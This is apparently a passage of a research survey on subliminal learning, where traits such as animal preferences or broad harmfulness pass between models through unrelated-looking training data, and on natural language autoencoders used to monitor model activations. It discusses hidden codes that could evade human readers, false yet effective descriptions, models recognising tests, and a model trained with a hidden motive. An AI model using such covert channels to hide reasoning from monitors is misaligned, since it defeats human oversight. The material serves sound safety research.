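Training on a text can give a model new associations, whereas a prompt can exploit only those the model already has. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait, such as a preference for owls, from one language model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the idea in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). Subliminal learning matters for imitative generalization because developers might train the stand-in reader on texts written by a model that started from the same weights.

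### The owl experiment

One model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining replies, typically about 10,000. It then answers questions about its favourite animal.

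Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through computer code and written mathematical reasoning. In another test, earlier training had made the teacher's behaviour broadly harmful, and its students became harmful too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

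Replications usually add a control student that trains on numbers from the same model without the instruction. Any difference between the two students must then come from the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all the replies. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), this sharply reduced the transfer, so the signal seemed to lie in the sequences rather than in particular numbers.

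The effect extends beyond the original tasks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new tasks tested, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that abilities as well as preferences can pass between models.

Transfer largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had contained clues about owls that any careful reader could detect, an unrelated student should have learned the preference too. The failure suggests that the numbers encoded the preference in a way specific to models that began as the same network.

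### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any input moves a student towards the teacher in general. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reduces the argument to a single step, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let θ₀ + d be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The matrix J(x) records how much each output on the input x changes when each weight changes slightly. If d is small, the teacher's output on x differs from the student's by about J(x)d. The student reduces half the squared difference by taking one gradient step with learning rate η, which changes its weights by

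s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d.

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with d:

d · s = η ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher whenever the teacher's weight change has altered the teacher's output on x. This holds even if x has no connection with the trait.

Suppose the teacher acquired the trait by taking one small gradient step on a loss L, so that d = −ε∇L. The student's step then changes L by about

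∇L · s = −(η/ε) ‖J(x)d‖² ≤ 0.

The student therefore improves, or at least gets no worse, at the teacher's task, even though it trained only on x. For example, L could measure how often a model names owls as its favourite animal, while x could be a list of numbers.

The result requires both models to start from the same weights, since otherwise the matrix J that describes the teacher's change would differ from the one that determines the student's step. It also requires the teacher to stay close to that starting point and the student to take one small step. In this version, the student is trained to match the teacher's output values directly, whereas the owl students saw only numbers sampled from the teacher's outputs. The theorem gives the direction of the student's step but no minimum size.

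Researchers have tested these limits on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits, and the student then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that, over 100 runs, students that had never trained on a digit classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

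These students took many steps, a case the theorem does not cover. Kitkana and Arora found that the imitation step still pointed slightly toward better digit recognition 78% of the time. Its average cosine similarity with the direction that improves digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When they removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

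How far the teacher moves from the starting point also matters. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, which moved its weights further. The teacher's own accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%, but the student's fell from 50% to chance. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive another limit for this kind of network. The fewer extra outputs the student imitates, the less of the teacher's ability it can acquire.

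### From weights to instructions

The theorem does not strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher's instruction does not change its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) connect the two using a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed the vector by averaging the difference that the instruction made to the teacher's internal activations. Adding this vector without the instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. Removing the vector while keeping the instruction stopped nearly all the transfer.

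Training on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along that direction to their original values, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The vector also helps explain why preferences for only some animals transfer. For example, the instruction to love raccoons produced a vector that did not make the model favour raccoons, and students did not acquire the preference.

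On this account, the same vector changes both the teacher's answers about animals and its choice of numbers. The effect on numbers is specific to one model, so those numbers aren't linked to the animal in an unrelated student. Other researchers have looked for the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues attributed it to pairs of words and numbers whose probabilities rise together, but Schrodi and colleagues found transfer even without those numbers. They traced the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently.

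### Disagreements about when transfer occurs

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that saves computing resources by restricting how the weights can change. A higher rank allows more kinds of change. Trait transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

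Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. On 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. This is good evidence that LoRA makes the effect easier to obtain but does not cause it.

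Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on context, and none of the other work covered here contradicts this. One student named wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 20% or less when the prompt was different or missing. A check on a student could therefore miss the trait if its context differs from the one used in training.

In a new study of unrelated models, Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models from the Pythia family and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

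| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models with different starting points, but sharing one makes a large difference. The medians exclude students that did not beat the controls, so typical transfer between unrelated models was weaker than these medians. The strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

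Tang and colleagues also revisited the shuffling result. They drew numbers independently at random, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. So in some models, much of the signal is a slight shift in number frequencies across thousands of examples, which no reader could find in a single example.

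The data may not have to come from a teacher model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with uniformly random numbers, estimated how training on each would affect a model's favourite animal, and skipped the unhelpful ones. This changed the model's stated preference. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe. Selection alone created the signal, as in the experiment where a speaker model chose among captions written by people.

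### Ordinary prose

Gisler and colleagues used training data much closer to readable background text than number lists are. They fixed the meaning of the data and let the teacher model choose only the wording. They gave the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software, and told it both to love a particular animal and to paraphrase each sentence faithfully. A second model scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

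Students of the dolphin teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser did, and students of the eagle teacher named eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students' preference for the animals still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant increase, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result.

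A different judge model rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found seven in the dolphin set that had softened or reversed an insult. But no people checked the paraphrases for fidelity, and the experiment used a single model. The wording may still have contained faint hints of meaning that both judges missed.

Such hints do seem to explain some other results with prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and the United Kingdom can pass between model families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the preference in this kind of data by reading closely. Close reading would not reveal a private convention, so this is a failure of filtering.

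### Whether rewording stops the transfer

Published findings on paraphrasing appear to conflict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) states that paraphrasing destroys the signal, citing Schrodi and colleagues. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students still acquire traits from paraphrased data in many configurations. Both results concern rewording the prompts while leaving the teacher's answers unchanged. Since a trait can depend on context, changing the prompts might weaken it without removing anything from the answers.

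Gisler and colleagues ran a different test, in which the teacher itself did the paraphrasing. Their result shows that rewording by a model with the trait can add a signal, but does not show whether rewording by a neutral model would remove it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that traits still passed through prose even when another model paraphrased every sample. This would be expected if the data contained faint hints of meaning, since a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning.

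The missing experiment is to have an unrelated model reword the dolphin teacher's paraphrases, then train a new student on the result. If the preference disappeared, the signal was in the wording, but if it remained, the sentences probably differed in meaning after all.

### What this means for a background text

The students in these experiments trained on the teacher's text, whereas a stand-in reader reads z but trains on people's judgements. If people write all those judgements themselves, the reader is not imitating the writing model, so the theorem does not apply.

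Traits could pass between the writer and the reader if developers share weights between the two models, as Barnes expected and Christiano suggested. Training the writer to produce more texts like its best ones would then also change the reader. Traits could also pass if the reader first practised by predicting the writer's texts, or if copies of the writer supplied some of the judgements, as they might in amplification.

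Suppose the writer has trained on the dog photos in D and learned the rule about snow, and the reader then trains on the writer's guides. The reader might move towards the rule even though no guide mentions snow. It would then rely on snow whichever guide it received, so comparing different wordings of a guide would not reveal this reliance.

This would also weaken the search. In the dog-breed example, an accurate guide saves a faithful reader about 531 bits over 1,000 photos compared with guessing. A reader that already uses snow gains only about 25 bits from the same guide, so its scores would be nearly the same for good and bad guides. No experiment has shown a rule about photographs passing through prose in this way, and most of the evidence concerns favourite animals.

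Some findings concern text that a model reads in a prompt without being trained on it. Zur and colleagues reported that a prompt about loving owls makes the number 087 more likely, and that prompts about a number can make an animal more likely. Chauhan and Shah found this second effect for 18 of 20 animals in a small Llama model trained to follow instructions, but for only one in the version without that training.

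*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search that resembles Christiano's. It starts from the training data and optimises a prompt, and the resulting prompts reflect the hidden trait. This is encouraging, because the prompts reveal something that nobody could see in the data. Yet the original instruction is also a clear case of hidden content. Feng and colleagues note that the teacher's replies are on average more probable with the instruction than without it. "You love owls" therefore helps a model predict lists of numbers, even though accepting it would not help a person predict them.

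Starting the writer and reader from different weights would be a sensible precaution, though the Pythia results suggest that it would reduce the transfer and might not eliminate it. Developers could also use the control from these experiments, training one reader on guides from a writer that had learned from D and another on guides from a writer that had not, then giving both readers the same guide. If the first reader labelled D more accurately, it would probably have learned something from its training texts that the guide does not state.

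## Explanations trained for a machine reader: natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, has several features that favour hidden content. An NLA is a pair of language models that start from the same weights. One describes an internal state of a third model in English, and the other rebuilds the state from the description. The two train together, and the second is trained to match the true state, so learning to decode a signal in the description improves its reconstructions. Anthropic uses the descriptions to look for things that its Claude models represent internally but do not write in their answers.

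### From a vector to English and back

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers, for every token. The NLAs for Claude work on activations from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the target model (the model under study).

The NLA has two halves, a writer and a reader, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. The writer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h, multiplied by a constant, replaces one word's embedding, and it produces a description z, four or five short passages long. The reader keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study. It receives the description without the original text and produces AR(z), an estimate of h.

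Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both halves to reduce the reconstruction error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Here E is an average over activations from a large collection of text and over the descriptions that the writer samples for each one. Dividing this error by the error from always guessing the average activation h̄ gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce.

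Each training step samples descriptions for a batch of activations and updates both models. The reader's update is ordinary regression. Its weights θ move against the gradient

∇L = E[∇‖h − AR(z)‖²],

with the gradient taken over θ. The descriptions are the inputs and the true activations are the targets.

The writer cannot learn this way, because the error does not change smoothly as one word replaces another. It learns by reinforcement learning with the reward r = −‖h − AR(z)‖². In its basic form, the update follows

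E[r ∇ log AV(z | h)],

where AV(z | h) is the probability that the writer gives to the description z, and the gradient is over the writer's weights. Descriptions with high rewards become more likely. For openly available models, the team used a variant called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and favours those that score above the group's average.

Within each training step, the writer is trained as if the reader were a fixed scorer. But the reader then trains on the writer's latest output, so an accidental habit of wording can gradually come to carry meaning between them, as faint textures did between the two halves of CycleGAN.

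The researchers acknowledge that this training goal does not require a description to be readable by people, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. If a string of repeated words reliably rebuilt an activation about Korean history, the loss would be as low as for an accurate description of it.

### What keeps the text in English

Two additions to the training keep the descriptions readable. The first is a warm start, which is supervised training before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 received snippets of text cut off at random points and wrote a summary of the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. One snippet about sixteenth-century Korea broke off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon", and Claude noted in its summary that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The supervised training then taught the writer to produce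 these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reader to produce the activation from the summary.

After this stage, FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4, about half of its final value. Claude had written the summaries using only the snippets, not the activations. The researchers say that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine what a model must be thinking, and that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs under bold headings lasted throughout the later training.

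Without the warm start, the writer at first produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, its text became garbled even though FVE was rising. These runs are the clearest evidence that reconstruction can improve without readable text, and they led the team to introduce the warm start.

The second addition is a penalty for drifting from the original style. It compares the writer's next-token probabilities with those the writer had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, multiplied by a coefficient. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) sets the coefficient at 0.01 for its own NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B.

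By a rough calculation, a penalty of this size discourages meaningless fragments much more than coded word choices. Suppose the original writer was equally likely to use "large" or "big" at some point in a description. The writer could turn this choice into a code by always using "big" for some activations and "large" for others. This adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence, which lowers the reward by about 0.007 units. Inserting a meaningless fragment that the original writer would have used once in a million times adds 13.8 to the divergence and lowers the reward by 0.14, twenty times as much. GRPO rescales rewards so that a typical difference within a group of descriptions is about 1 unit. The code would therefore increase the net reward even if it improved reconstruction by only a hundredth of that difference.

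The penalty protects meaning better than a general fluency test would. In Lee and colleagues' translation experiment, a sentence about democracy could replace one about elephants without any loss of fluency. The NLA's penalty depends on the activation, so a fluent description of the wrong subject would still be improbable under the original writer. The penalty does not offer this protection against a code made of synonyms.

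### Anthropic's tests for hidden content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained more than their ordinary meaning by altering them and measuring how much FVE fell when the reader received the altered versions. They repeated the measurements at different points in training because, if a code were developing, FVE should become more sensitive to changes in the descriptions' form.

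Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each caused only a small drop in FVE. The gap between original and altered descriptions did not widen with training. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of steganography.

The French translation is a demanding test because it erases many choices between English synonyms. A translator might well use *grand* for both "large" and "big". The reader had also learned from the writer's English descriptions, so some loss would be likely even if they contained no code. By contrast, saving one of CycleGAN's maps as a JPEG was enough to destroy the reconstruction.

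Two other alterations reduced FVE substantially. One rewrote each description to make it coherent, which included removing contradictory claims, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The gap may have grown later in training for both. Both remove information, so the researchers expected a loss and did not consider it clear evidence of a code.

That is a reasonable judgement, but it leaves the contradictory claims unexplained. Perhaps the writer gave two guesses, each partly true. Or the reader might have learned to interpret certain contradictions in a way that would not occur to a person. Removing an equal number of claims that do not contradict one another would help distinguish these possibilities. If that lowered FVE much less than removing the contradictory ones, the contradictions would need a closer look.

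FVE is also poor at detecting small codes. If an activation had 4,000 independent directions with equal variance, a code that conveyed one of them perfectly would raise FVE by only 0.00025, far too little to notice in a test of this kind. Variance in real activations is less evenly spread, but a direction can matter much more than its share of the variance suggests. In the experiments on subliminal learning, a single steering vector was enough to pass on a preference for owls.

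Paraphrasing and translation also preserve a description's claims, so they would preserve a code that used the claims themselves. For example, if the reader could infer something about the target's state from which Korean king the description named, it could still infer this from a French translation.

### Evidence that the words carry their ordinary meaning

In another experiment, the team changed the meaning of a description to see whether the reader would respond. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of Claude's state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reader turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them to Claude's activation.

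With a strong enough push, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy. In a second experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers.

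These edits show that the reader uses at least some words much as a person would. If the text were a purely private code, the effect of "mouse" would have been unpredictable. The edits do not rule out an additional signal in the same text, because the difference between the two vectors cancels anything the descriptions share.

Results with other readers support the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B itself answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the documents for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

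The main scores came from Claude Opus 4.8, which had to infer the answers from the descriptions. Claude comes from a different developer than Qwen3-8B, which might share private associations with an NLA built from it. The scores rose sharply early in training, so much of the added information must have been available to a reader that had never trained with the writer. Because Claude is not a person, this doesn't establish that people could read the same information.

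### Declining prose and invented details

The descriptions became more useful in Anthropic's tests as training continued, but their writing quality fell steadily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were not surprised, since they did not reward good writing. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm they had applied to the reward slowed training but substantially improved writing quality and coherence at the same FVE. The readability of an NLA's descriptions can thus depend on a technical choice made for other reasons.

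False claims were common from the start, and their rate stayed roughly flat. For the couplet about the carrot, the writer quoted a nonexistent line about wearing a white jacket. One of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs described a Korean language programme's announcement offering Cornell gift cards. It correctly identified students, Korean classes and the closing words about raising awareness, but named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago instead of Cornell.

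Such mistakes may still help the machine reader. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the results were noisy. Removing a false claim related to the subject hurt more than removing an unrelated false claim. The reader may have learned, for example, that the name of a particular university often means only that the text concerns some American university. A person unfamiliar with the writer's habits would take the name literally. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows that a text identifies a state, but not that it describes the state truly. Later experiments and proofs examine how misleading a successful description can be.

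Users have adapted to these errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by independent means. Broad claims were more often correct than specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The advice is sensible, but people who follow it deliberately ignore many details that the machine reader uses. The text is therefore only partly legible, because what a person takes from it is only part of what determines the reconstruction.

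### Copying instead of describing

The writer can also score well by quoting the original text. The reader is made of the target's own early layers, so it could recompute much of the activation from the quotation. A person would learn nothing from the quotation beyond what is already in the transcript.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quoting in their NLAs, but it did not dominate. Complete copying was impossible because descriptions had to stay under 500 tokens and many of the original texts were longer.

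Bazzani and Mossing tested how much partial copying could contribute to the score. They trained a version whose writer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reader they trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full 12-token NLA reached about 0.8. Most of that NLA's score could therefore have come from quotation, though its results on the auditing tests were not much worse.

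Quoting is not steganography, because the quoted words are visible. It is also doubtful that quoting counts as hidden content, since any similar model could draw the same conclusions from the quotation. But for a person trying to understand the target's state, the result is much the same as if content were hidden. The machine reader recovers a state that includes, for example, a guess about the author's age, while the person learns only the author's words.

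### When better reconstruction stops helping people

FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. The finished Claude NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE throughout than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests of how informative the descriptions were. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but a higher FVE evidently does not guarantee more informative descriptions.

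Bazzani and Mossing found a clearer divergence within single training runs. Averaged over 12 runs of 500 iterations each, every test score improved greatly in the first 100 iterations, but two then declined while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method behind Qwen's answer to a mathematics problem, and the other whether they revealed the period of a book. This can happen without any code in the descriptions. The researchers suggest that information more useful for reconstruction replaces less useful information, even if an auditor would prefer the latter.

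The team also tried rewarding accuracy. For 50 more iterations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 by checking its claims against the source text and several sampled continuations. Training with these scores, which accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, made checkable claims considerably more accurate. When the team had applied similar supervision throughout training, the descriptions had become vague. They called the announcement about Korean classes an "academic event" in a "likely university setting", which avoided naming the wrong universities but was less informative.

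Under its instructions, this judge neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check. This gap is important because those claims are the main reason for using an NLA. They are also a natural place for hidden content, as the Alignment Research Center warned that a model could put messages into claims nobody can check.

### How NLAs differ from a background text

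Both methods reward a text for its usefulness to a reader, and their objectives have a similar form. If the reader predicts that h is normally distributed around AR(z) with a fixed variance, the negative squared error equals the log-probability of the true activation, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. It therefore corresponds to Christiano's sum of log f(y | x, z). Writing AV₀ for the writer as it was after the warm start, the drift penalty with coefficient β contributes

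β E[log AV₀(z | h)] + β H,

where H is the entropy of the writer's distribution, a measure of how varied its descriptions are. The first term occupies the place of log Prior(z), but it measures how likely the original writer was to produce the text. No person judges whether a description is plausible, so the objective has no human prior score. The accuracy judge is the nearest substitute, and it is another model.

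The larger difference is in how the reader is trained. Christiano's f learns to match people's judgements, while an NLA's reader is trained to match the true activation, which rewards it for using any signal it can decode. Developers could not easily train the reader on human answers instead, because people cannot read a description and write down the thousands of numbers it implies.

An NLA also writes a new description for every activation, so it can record details of individual cases, as CycleGAN's maps did. In these respects, it is a harder test of readable text than Christiano's proposal would be, and the small losses from paraphrasing are encouraging. But a search over background texts could run much longer than this training did, and it would have no warm start unless developers supplied one.

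Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start with preventing an immediate collapse into steganography. They think enough optimisation would probably cause one eventually, though none of their reported runs with the warm start had collapsed. Developers who want higher FVE have to train for longer, which increases the pressure towards steganography. Training with paraphrased descriptions is one possible way to resist that pressure.

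### Use in audits and monitoring

Despite these weaknesses, NLAs have helped auditors find faults in models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that Claude represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. This led the team to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The faulty data confirmed the discovery, so it did not depend on trusting the descriptions.

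Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm. According to Anthropic, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic generally lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. This supports a connection between the descriptions and whether Claude recognises tests, but it does not show that the percentages are accurate.

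In another experiment, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools.

In May 2026, it was impractical to use an NLA to describe all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens or to monitor a model throughout its training, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Bazzani and Mossing later reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over stretches of up to 256 tokens. Averaging over stretches up to the length of an invented passage made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented a result, but averaging made it harder to find a secret word that was most detectable at a single token.

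Demand for such tools has grown because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. Such tools are also in demand for investigating unwanted behaviour, which often depends on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted.

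## False or relabelled explanations that still work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can rebuild a model's internal state well from a description in which almost every claim is false. Researchers showed this in 2026 by changing the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites their result in support of a more general proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will learn the truth from the descriptions.

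### Starting from false descriptions

The researchers trained NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. Claude wrote the usual summaries for the ordinary version. For the false version, it identified the features a summary would normally cover and then wrote something related but untrue. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude's false description traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century but correctly quoted the snippet's last word, "wheat". Claude nearly always got the ending right, even in the false descriptions.

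After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 compared their claims with 1,000 new source texts. The table shows the FVE and how many claims fitted the source.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the ordinary version still made about ten times as many plausible claims. Training also made the ordinary descriptions less plausible. These were small NLAs, and larger ones do better. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were plausible, although its FVE was only 0.61.

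Training did remove some false material. In another run, the researchers ended every initial summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato. The NLA's writer learned to add the sentence, but it disappeared from every description within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes gives the reader no information about the activation, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. The researchers also had Claude work a love of Carthage into its metaphors, and mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200.

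The sentence disappeared because it was useless for reconstruction, not because it was false. A false claim that varies with the source text can help with reconstruction, and the training objective gives no reason to remove it.

The researchers suggested two explanations for the high FVE of the false version. One is that a few true details are enough. Each description had three paragraphs, and the last discussed the final token of the source text. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph ruined reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affected it. An NLA that started from the last paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. In the false version, this paragraph usually quoted the ending of the source text correctly.

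The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the source text in a way the reader can learn. For example, if Claude tended to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American crafts, the reader could learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of Latin America. People who took the word literally would miss that meaning, so it would be hidden content.

The experiment does not prove that such a code exists, because it did not separate the effect of a code from that of information anyone can read. Anyone can read a correctly quoted ending, and even a false claim about Portuguese textiles can show that the text is about textiles. Researchers could test for a code by swapping the false claims between descriptions on the same subject while leaving the quoted endings in place. If FVE hardly fell, that would mean the false details contributed little.

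### The relabelling proof

Denamganaï's proof starts from an NLA whose descriptions are perfectly clear and changes what the words mean. Let σ be a rule that replaces every possible description with another, without ever turning two different descriptions into the same one. The writer AV produces its usual description z and then applies σ. The reader AR reverses the change before it rebuilds the activation. The result is

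AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z).

The reconstruction is unchanged, and so is any score that depends only on converting the activation to text and back.

The simplest case is a rule that swaps two words, such as "reward" and "penalty".

| What the model represents | Original description | Relabelled description | What the reader recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects a reward | "expects a reward" | "expects a penalty" | Expects a reward |
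| It expects a penalty | "expects a penalty" | "expects a reward" | Expects a penalty |

Both versions have the same FVE, but someone who takes the relabelled descriptions at face value is wrong every time.

A second proposition is that a person who reads relabelled text with ordinary meanings in mind gets the same results as one who reads the original text with the meanings swapped. How well people can use an NLA therefore depends on whether its writer uses words as they do. A perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee this, because relabelling leaves the score unchanged. If σ replaced descriptions at random, people could only guess.

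The proof shows what is possible but not what training is likely to produce. Denamganaï allows that, among NLAs that developers actually train, those with higher reconstruction scores may also be easier to understand. The drift penalty in real training also treats an NLA and its relabelled version differently, but it favours the initial style whether or not the initial claims were true. If an NLA started from false descriptions, the penalty would help preserve them.

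Editing the descriptions can also reveal a relabelling. In Anthropic's experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" moved Claude's choices in the direction the words' ordinary meanings suggest. If the NLA had swapped the two meanings, the choices would have moved the other way. Such an edit tests only the words it changes, so other words could still be relabelled.

### Recognising a conversation without its details

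Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help someone choose between competing accounts of a conversation. The tests used 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Google's Gemma-3-12B, each with its publicly released NLA. A language model wrote short true accounts of aspects of each conversation, such as the topic or the user's requests, then produced up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one rival changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a time-travelling one. In an easier version of the test, the rivals were accounts of other conversations.

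Success means the share of rivals that a judge ranks below the true account. Edited accounts can sound slightly unnatural, so a judge may succeed without any useful evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from an unrelated conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (success − floor) / (1 − floor).

A language model that read Qwen's descriptions had a success rate of 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. Its gain was 0.052/0.437, or about 12% of the possible improvement. The table gives the gains for Qwen. The last column shows the results of repeating the harder test with the true account reworded, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising its phrasing.

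| Judge | Accounts of other conversations | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the conversation | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model with the description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's reader with the description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe with the activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

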